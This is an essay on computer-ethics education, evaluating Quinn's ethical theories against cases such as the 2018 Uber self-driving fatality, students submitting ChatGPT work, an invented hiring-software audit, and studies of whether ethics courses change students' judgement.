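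Jatavallabha (2024), in *Tesla's Autopilot*, analyzes the same crash with a different method, applying eight tests to five possible remedies. Some of the tests resemble Quinn's theories; the harm test, for example, concerns consequences, and the virtue test concerns character. But every remedy, from better driver education to closer monitoring of drivers, does reasonably well on nearly every test, so the tests give little help in choosing among them. Quinn's theories conflict with one another, so a student has to say which consideration matters more.

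On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as other things, including a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving.

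An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary but was looking at a phone. The Board named this inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. It faulted Arizona for insufficient oversight. Herzberg's decision to cross there was another factor. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not criminally charge Uber.

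Quinn's three defendants fit this case only roughly. The operator resembles the technician, but Uber was both the hospital and the programmer, since it wrote the software and put the car on the road. The technician in Tyler also had no way to know that the correction had failed, whereas the operator in Tempe knew that the job was to watch the road. Uber's share of the responsibility is still not small, because a company that asks one person to watch a car drive itself for hours can foresee that their attention will lapse.

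Uber still bears a significant share of the responsibility, because a company that asks one person to watch a car drive itself for hours can foresee that the person's attention will lapse.

In *Self-Driving Cars*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) apply a set of rules for computing that fits both accidents. Under these rules, the people who design, develop or deploy a system are responsible for its foreseeable effects, and they share this responsibility with those who knowingly use it. One person's guilt does not reduce another's, which Quinn's jury could easily miss because it divides responsibility among the roles.

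The theories are more useful before an accident, when a company or a government is deciding whether to allow the cars. Zarkoob has students debate whether self-driving cars should be allowed once they are "at least slightly safer than the average human driver". According to slides from UMBC (2022), a university in Maryland, about 40,000 drivers and passengers die on American roads each year. Replacing all human driving with cars that were 5 percent safer would save about 2,000 of those lives, so an act utilitarian would find it hard to justify waiting.

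*Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a discussion among four academics, is more cautious. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, once set the requirement at 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, partly because a car may turn out to be less safe on the road than in testing. His team found that a common vision system repeatedly failed to detect people in high-visibility clothing, so a car could be safer on average but more dangerous for road workers. An act utilitarian can count any resulting deaths only as part of the total.

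### Carla and ChatGPT

Hall's slides add a second version of the case of Carla, the student who buys her last report. In this version, she "uses ChatGPT, and submits it as her own work". Hall gives the same Kantian evaluation for both versions, but not all of it applies to the ChatGPT version.

Carla's rule was that you may claim credit for work performed by someone else. If ChatGPT is not "someone", the rule no longer describes what she did, but changing the wording to "work you did not do" fixes this. The new rule is still self-defeating, because the argument never depended on who wrote the report.

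The argument about the professor also still applies, since Carla deceives the professor in order to pass. But Hall also suggests that Carla treats the original writer merely as a means of getting material, when she could have learned from that person and written her own report. With ChatGPT, there is no such writer. The use of many people's writing to train the model, perhaps without their consent, would be an objection to the company that trained it, or to everyone who uses it, including students who have permission, so it does not explain what is wrong with cheating. The argument about the writer was not strong in the original case either, because someone who sells reports has agreed to the sale.

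Whether a course permits AI use matters a great deal. UBC's 2025 course lets students draft their essays with ChatGPT, but they must write the final version in a supervised room without notes or electronic devices. A student who follows these rules deceives nobody, and everyone could do the same without making the essays worthless as evidence. The course has also made part of Kant's thought experiment real, because a professor has good reason to stop giving credit for work done at home once any student can get a report in seconds.

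### An invented case: hiring software

The following case and its numbers are invented. An employer has 500 qualified applicants, 400 from group A and 100 from group B, and enough jobs for all of them. An audit shows how many each screening method would wrongly reject:

| Method | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 48 (12%) | 12 (12%) | 60 (12%) |
| Software | 20 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 40 (8%) |

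The software makes 20 fewer mistakes overall but 8 more in group B. Should the employer use it?

An act utilitarian will approve of using the software if each mistake does the same harm. A wrong rejection may hurt people in group B more, because they have fewer other chances. But the software wrongly rejects 28 fewer people in A and 8 more in B, so the verdict reverses only if a wrong rejection in B does more than 3.5 times as much harm as one in A (28 ÷ 8). Act utilitarianism requires the best available action, however, and the employer has another option. If people reviewed the software's rejections and caught half of its mistakes, only 10 people in each group would be wrongly rejected. Both groups would then do better than with human screeners, and an act utilitarian would have to choose this option unless the review was very expensive.

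A Kantian might start with the rule that an employer may use whichever method makes the fewest mistakes, which everyone could follow without contradiction. Hall also recommends reversing roles and treating a bad reaction as a warning sign. A qualified applicant from group B would object to the software, but the 48 people in group A could object just as strongly to the human screeners. The means-and-ends version is more helpful. An employer who has seen the audit and still tells applicants that they all have an equal chance is deceiving group B. A Kantian would require the employer to disclose the problem and let rejected applicants give their reasons to a person.

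A rule utilitarian asks what would happen if every employer used the same software. Suppose a qualified applicant from group B applies to five employers. If the employers use human screeners who make mistakes independently, the chance that all five wrongly reject the applicant is 0.12⁵, or about 1 in 40,000. If all five use the same software and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 20 percent. The software would keep 40 of the 500 applicants from getting any job, 20 of them from group B, while independent human screeners would do this to almost nobody. Being unable to find any job is much worse than missing out on one, so the rule does more harm than good.

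Human screeners share prejudices, so their mistakes are not fully independent. If more than two-thirds of the 60 people whom one employer wrongly rejected were also rejected everywhere else, human screeners would shut out more people than the software does. In "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman make the related argument that an arbitrary decision by one employer may not be a serious wrong, but that the same arbitrary decision across a whole sector unfairly closes off people's opportunities.

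For a social contract theorist, the answer depends on how people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. A qualified applicant who did not know their group would face a 12 percent risk of wrongful rejection from human screeners and an 8 percent risk from the software. The economist John Harsanyi thought rational people in this position would choose the best average, which favors the software. Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off, which favors the human screeners, because the worst-off group faces a 12 percent risk with them and a 20 percent risk with the software. The software also fails Rawls's fair-chance condition, because equally qualified people in group B are four times as likely to be wrongly rejected. Quinn follows Rawls, so the framework's social contract verdict is against the software, at least until its developer reduces the gap.

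A virtue ethicist would ask what a fair and honest manager would do after reading the audit. Such a manager would probably find out why the software fails group B and have people check its rejections in the meantime. They would not ignore group B just because the total had improved, but they would also think carefully before going back to rejecting 48 people in group A. This is good advice, but it doesn't specify how large a remaining gap a fair manager could accept.

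The cause may be the training data, for instance if it included few people from group B. But according to the UMBC bias lecture (2022), biased results also come from design assumptions, how developers test a system and which errors they choose to tolerate. So the developer, as well as the employer, has choices to answer for.

### AI systems as agents

In all these cases, the theories apply to the people who build, deploy or use a system. Quinn limits ethics to voluntary moral choices, and hiring software makes no such choice when it rejects an applicant. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Accountability* makes a similar point about the Uber crash, observing that we have built computers that make errors but not machines that understand those errors or suffer for them.

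Some researchers think this leaves out the question of whether AI systems are themselves agents. In the discussion with Koopman, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers says we can treat AI like nuclear power, as a technology whose benefits and drawbacks people must weigh, or as a set of agents that form their own models of the world and make their own ethical decisions. On the second view, developers also have to work out how a machine should represent and use ethical knowledge. *Commentary on "Three Scenarios with Self-Driving Vehicles"* says that responsibility is harder to assign because the status of autonomous vehicles as agents is unclear.

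Quinn's five theories do not settle whether an AI system has duties or whether its welfare counts, because they use different criteria. Kant's moral law applies to rational beings, which need not be human. Utilitarianism counts the welfare of anything that can be happy or unhappy, and Hall's slides accordingly refer to all affected "beings". Social contract theory requires parties who can accept and keep rules, and virtue ethics requires someone with a character to develop. An AI system that could reason about moral rules but felt nothing might therefore have duties under Kantianism, but its welfare would not count under utilitarianism. If a system could suffer but could not keep an agreement, utilitarians would count its welfare, but it could not be a party to the social contract.

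If a future machine qualified as an agent, it would be a fourth defendant in Quinn's role-play. The programmer could still be convicted along with the machine, under the rule that responsibility is not zero-sum.

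## Does analysing cases by ethical theory improve judgement?

In the paper that describes the Therac-25 role-play, Quinn argues that computer scientists should teach computer ethics themselves. Most departments have mathematicians teach mathematics, but computer science professors then use that mathematics in their own classes. Many are reluctant to raise moral questions there, so students who learn ethics only from philosophers may never see a computer scientist "doing ethics". Professors who teach the ethics course set an example, and they may begin to raise ethical questions in their other courses. A course taught within the department also has more time for the problems programmers face at work.

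In April and May 2005, Quinn polled 50 of the roughly 200 accredited computer science programs in the United States. Of these, 55 percent required an ethics course within the department, 15 percent required one in another department, typically philosophy, and 30 percent covered ethics in other courses. The University of Alabama in Huntsville, where computer science and philosophy take turns teaching the course, counted as half a program in each of the first two groups. Some departments chose a separate course because accreditors wanted to see graded work on ethics, which such a course reliably produces.

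Quinn admits that many computer scientists don't know how to teach ethics. He thinks they can learn by studying and by asking colleagues in philosophy, provided their departments reward the effort in pay and promotion. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) objects that computer scientists with minimal training in ethics still teach many of these courses. A joint course could supply both the role model and the expertise. In *Five Years Teaching Ethics and Computing*, Partridge, Gorin and colleagues (2024) describe one that their philosophy and computer science departments run, and they credit much of its success to philosophy beyond moral theory.

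### When the theories conflict

In a typical term paper, Quinn's students present an ethical issue about information technology and analyze it twice, once with a consequentialist theory, which judges actions by their results, and once with a nonconsequentialist theory such as Kantianism. When there are good arguments on both sides, many students find it hard to say which is stronger, but Quinn insists that they choose a side and defend it.

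The framework has no rule for ranking theories that conflict, so the final decision is the student's. Students can't settle it by counting theories, because the result depends on which theories are listed. Copying the CD for a bedridden friend is wrong under most of the theories on Quinn's list, but utilitarianism appears there twice and Kantianism once, and Quinn added virtue ethics only later.

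The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose a better method in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Roughly, we should weight each theory by how likely we think it is to be true and by how much is at stake according to that theory. Suppose a student gives act utilitarianism a 60 percent chance of being true and Kantianism 40 percent. Under act utilitarianism, copying the CD produces $25 of benefit. If the Kantian wrong is as bad as losing *K* dollars of benefit, the student should copy the CD only if 0.6 × 25 is greater than 0.4 × *K*, which means *K* must be below 37.5. Kant's theory gives no way to tell whether it is. The three philosophers think we can often make such comparisons, but a student would have to supply the value of *K*.

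One objection to this freedom is that students will decide what they want and then pick a theory to fit. There is some evidence that even experts do this. In "Expertise in Moral Reasoning?" (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers hypothetical cases in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and also which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

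A defender of Quinn can reply that each argument must still persuade a sceptical but open-minded audience. This requirement exposes bad arguments, such as one that leaves out an affected party. It does less to settle a dispute between two good arguments, since a sceptic who finds Kant convincing has no reason to accept an argument that adds up benefits. But the audience can also demand consistency. Someone who justifies copying the CD by adding up benefits should accept the same method when the state wants to demolish their house for a highway, and few people who picked the theory for convenience will be comfortable doing so.

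Quinn's assignments also help. For the term paper, students have to work through a theory they may not like, and for classroom debates, Quinn suggests asking them to argue against their own position. He finds that people with strong feelings about an issue often struggle to argue their own side logically, and can concentrate better on facts and logic when arguing the other.

### Starting from cases instead

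In *Case-based analysis*, Quinn (2006) offers a bottom-up method that compares a new case with cases on which people already agree, instead of starting from a chosen theory. Quinn tries it on three test cases, in Internet etiquette, intellectual property and privacy, and recommends it as a useful classroom alternative to Kantianism, utilitarianism and other "top-down" methods.

Philosophers call this way of reasoning casuistry. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), after working with a US commission on research with human subjects. The commission's members often agreed on what to do in a case but disagreed about why. *Introduction*, an article on why teachers use cases, explains that casuists compare similar cases with a paradigm case, a clear example of right or wrong conduct.

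Here is an invented privacy case. A company provides its employees with a chatbot, and a manager wants to read one employee's conversations with it. A casuist could proceed like this:

1. Find a similar act that is clearly wrong, such as a landlord opening a tenant's sealed letters.
2. Find one that is clearly acceptable, such as a manager reading a notice that an employee has pinned to the office board.
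3. Identify the differences that matter. The tenant expects privacy and the landlord has no need to know, while the employee wants people to read the notice.
4. Decide which example the new case resembles more.

The case is closer to the notice if the company has warned employees that it reads their chats and the manager is investigating a security breach. It is closer to the letters if the company promised privacy and the employee asked the chatbot about a medical condition.

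People who could never agree on a theory might agree on this. But someone has to decide which differences between the cases matter. The manager may say that the company owns the chatbot, and we would have to answer that the landlord owns the building and still may not open the letters. Kantians have much the same difficulty deciding which details belong in a rule. Casuistry also depends on the agreed verdicts being right. Many employers once agreed that it was fine to ask a woman at an interview whether she planned to have children, and it would have been hard to criticize that practice using a method that started from their agreement.

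Coleman, in *Casuistry and computer ethics*, argues that casuistry describes how computer ethicists reason more accurately than other accounts do. That may be because we often can't apply the theories until we have decided what a new technology is. *Teaching Computer Ethics* includes James Moor's argument that we usually can't apply a theory mechanically to computing, because we often lack clear concepts as well as policies. Moor's example is the computer program, which we might regard as an idea that nobody can own, as a piece of writing or as a process. Comparisons with familiar cases can help us settle such questions, including whether ChatGPT counts as "someone" whose work Carla claimed. We can then use the theories to question the verdicts on the familiar cases.

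### What the list leaves out

Quinn's nine theories do not include care ethics, which Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed in the 1980s. Care ethicists begin with people who depend on one another, such as parents and children, rather than with independent strangers who negotiate rules. Quinn's defenders could say that virtue ethics covers this ground, since Josh can use it to consider what he owes Matt as a friend. But Virginia Held argues in *The Ethics of Care* (2006) that virtue ethics evaluates a person's dispositions, whereas care ethics evaluates the relationship itself. The difference is small for Josh and Matt, but it would matter more for a robot that looks after elderly people, where we might ask what happens to the relationship even if everyone involved has a good character.

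The five accepted theories also come from Europe and North America. In "Toward an African Moral Theory" (2007), Thaddeus Metz draws on African ideas about community to defend the principle that an act is right to the extent that it produces harmony and reduces discord. On this view, breaking up a neighborhood to build a highway is bad in itself, regardless of the residents' total losses. Metz's principle seems to pass Quinn's test, because people from anywhere can follow and dispute the argument for it.

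Five theories are already a lot for students who have never studied philosophy, but that does not explain why all five should come from one tradition. The 2023 curriculum guidelines from three computing bodies, the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the AAAI, support the critics on this point. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) reports that the guidelines' goal for ethics education is for students to understand how society and computer science influence each other, and their own role in that relationship. In the unit on ethical analysis, students are expected to learn ethical theories, recognize fallacies and justify decisions on ethical grounds. The unit also includes a warning that traditional Western frameworks are not all-inclusive and that no single framework is best. A course based on Quinn's chapter would meet much of this, but the instructor would have to add other traditions.

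### Individuals and institutions

Another criticism is that theory-led teaching focuses on what one person should do, when most harm from technology comes from organizations. Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021), in *You Can't Sit With Us*, surveyed 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities and read the full syllabus for 84 of them. They list *Ethics for the Information Age* among the works often used in computer science courses. Courses in the humanities and social sciences favored other books, such as Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, and paid more attention to the people who make decisions about algorithms and those affected by them. Computer science readings more often treated these problems as matters of engineering responsibility or system control.

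Raji and colleagues think this produces the "ethical unicorn", an engineer with a little social awareness who expects to solve everything alone. Engineers are often absent when executives or salespeople make the harmful decision. Even when an engineer takes part, the organization may matter more than the engineer. A Royal Commission blamed the engineer Theodore Cooper for the collapse of the Quebec Bridge in 1907, but a later review of the organization pointed to confused contracts.

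The criticism applies to Quinn's Therac-25 exercise, which puts the programmer on trial and leaves out the manufacturer, but it applies less well to the theories themselves. Rawls wrote his principles of justice for institutions, and in the hiring example a rule utilitarian found the most serious problem by asking what would happen if every employer used the same software. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025), an analysis of syllabi, notes that courses on fairness and ethics do not widely use the term "justice", whereas Quinn's chapter does introduce students to two principles of justice.

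Students need some history, economics and sociology to understand why a company cut its safety budget or who could have stopped it, which the ethical theories don't explain. *Beyond case studies* (2023) recommends teaching these subjects in addition to ethical philosophy, and points out that well-known critics of biased technology, including Ruha Benjamin and Joy Buolamwini, knew a great deal about racism and its history. The example of a few successful critics doesn't show what an ordinary class would gain, but it is plausible that students have to learn to notice a harm before they can weigh it.

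The choice of cases can also hide the option of not building a system. *Oh No, Not Another Trolley!* (Williams, Smarr and colleagues, 2021), a study of computing students' written answers to ethical scenarios, argues that some systems may be inherently unethical whether or not they are fair. A student who only compares two versions of a system will never conclude that nobody should build it. Quinn's theories allow that conclusion, but the instructor has to leave the option open. Act utilitarianism even requires students to consider it, because building nothing might be the best available action.

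Computer scientists can teach about institutions. *Reading Assignments for CSE/ROB 543* (Kuipers, 2026), for an AI ethics course at the University of Michigan, gives the main ethical theories one lecture of 27. Surveillance and privacy get five lectures, and jobs, inequality and corporations get another five. *Beyond Computer Ethics*, Rogaway's course reader at the University of California, Davis, lists 121 items, only five of them under philosophical ethics. Other sections cover capitalism, war and surveillance. Students on these courses probably learn more than Quinn's readers about who holds power over technology, but get less practice in defending a verdict.

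### What the studies measure

Most studies of computing ethics courses ask students what they thought of the teaching or of themselves. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports on a Harvard pilot that put short ethics sessions into ordinary computer science courses. In every course, more than 80 percent of the students who answered a survey agreed that the session was interesting. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the students reasoned better afterwards. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* observes that such programs are based on the assumption that more ethics education will produce more ethical practitioners. It adds that it is difficult to find out how likely students are to use what they learned.

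Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, used a more careful questionnaire. They surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States and compared people who had taken a computing ethics or professionalism course with people who had not, adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and student status. These are the standardized coefficients, where zero means no association:

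| What the questions measured | Association with taking a course |
|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own ability to deal with ethical issues | 0.30 |
| Belief that workplaces respond to ethical concerns | 0.27 |
| Belief that technology can solve any problem | 0.17 |
| Valuing ethics training | 0.11 |
| Valuing marginalized people's perspectives | 0.08 (not statistically significant) |

Having taken a course is most strongly associated with confidence, which is not the same as skill. The measure of belief in technological solutions is closer to a test of judgement, because some of its questions have right answers. One statement is that large enough datasets "can overcome any bias in collection", which is false because if a hiring dataset leaves out group B, collecting more records in the same way will not help. Yet people who had taken a course agreed with such statements slightly more than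 those who had not.

The survey does not show that the courses made anyone's judgement worse, because it compared different people at one time, and those who chose a course may already have been more confident and more optimistic about technology. It also did not record what the courses taught, so some may have used ethical theories heavily and others not at all. Padiyath and colleagues add that two systematic reviews of computing ethics teaching found little use of validated surveys, which makes it hard to compare courses.

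Research outside computing is a little more informative. Alison Antes and colleagues combined 26 evaluations in "A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences" (2009) and found a modest overall benefit. Separate seminars did better than ethics lessons inside other courses, and the more successful programs were interactive and used cases. This supports Quinn's preference for a separate course with plenty of discussion, but it doesn't show whether five theories help. However, Padiyath (2026), in *WIP*, reports that the University of Michigan's computing department considers its own separate course, which dates from about 2000, outmoded.

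In "Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?" (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 philosophy students to a class on the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. They checked campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52 percent in the other group. So an ethics class can change what people do. Whether it improved their judgement depends on whether eating meat is wrong, which is the question the class was debating.

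Quinn's theories disagree about the right answers, which makes it hard to test his method by checking whether students reach them. A researcher could instead measure things that supporters of all five theories value, such as whether students notice everyone affected, whether their verdicts stay the same when the cases come in a different order, and whether they can state an opposing argument fairly. One group of students could learn the theories, another could practise case-based analysis, and a third could discuss the cases without a method. Graders would then mark answers to new cases without knowing which group each answer came from. There appears to be no published study of this kind on Quinn's book.
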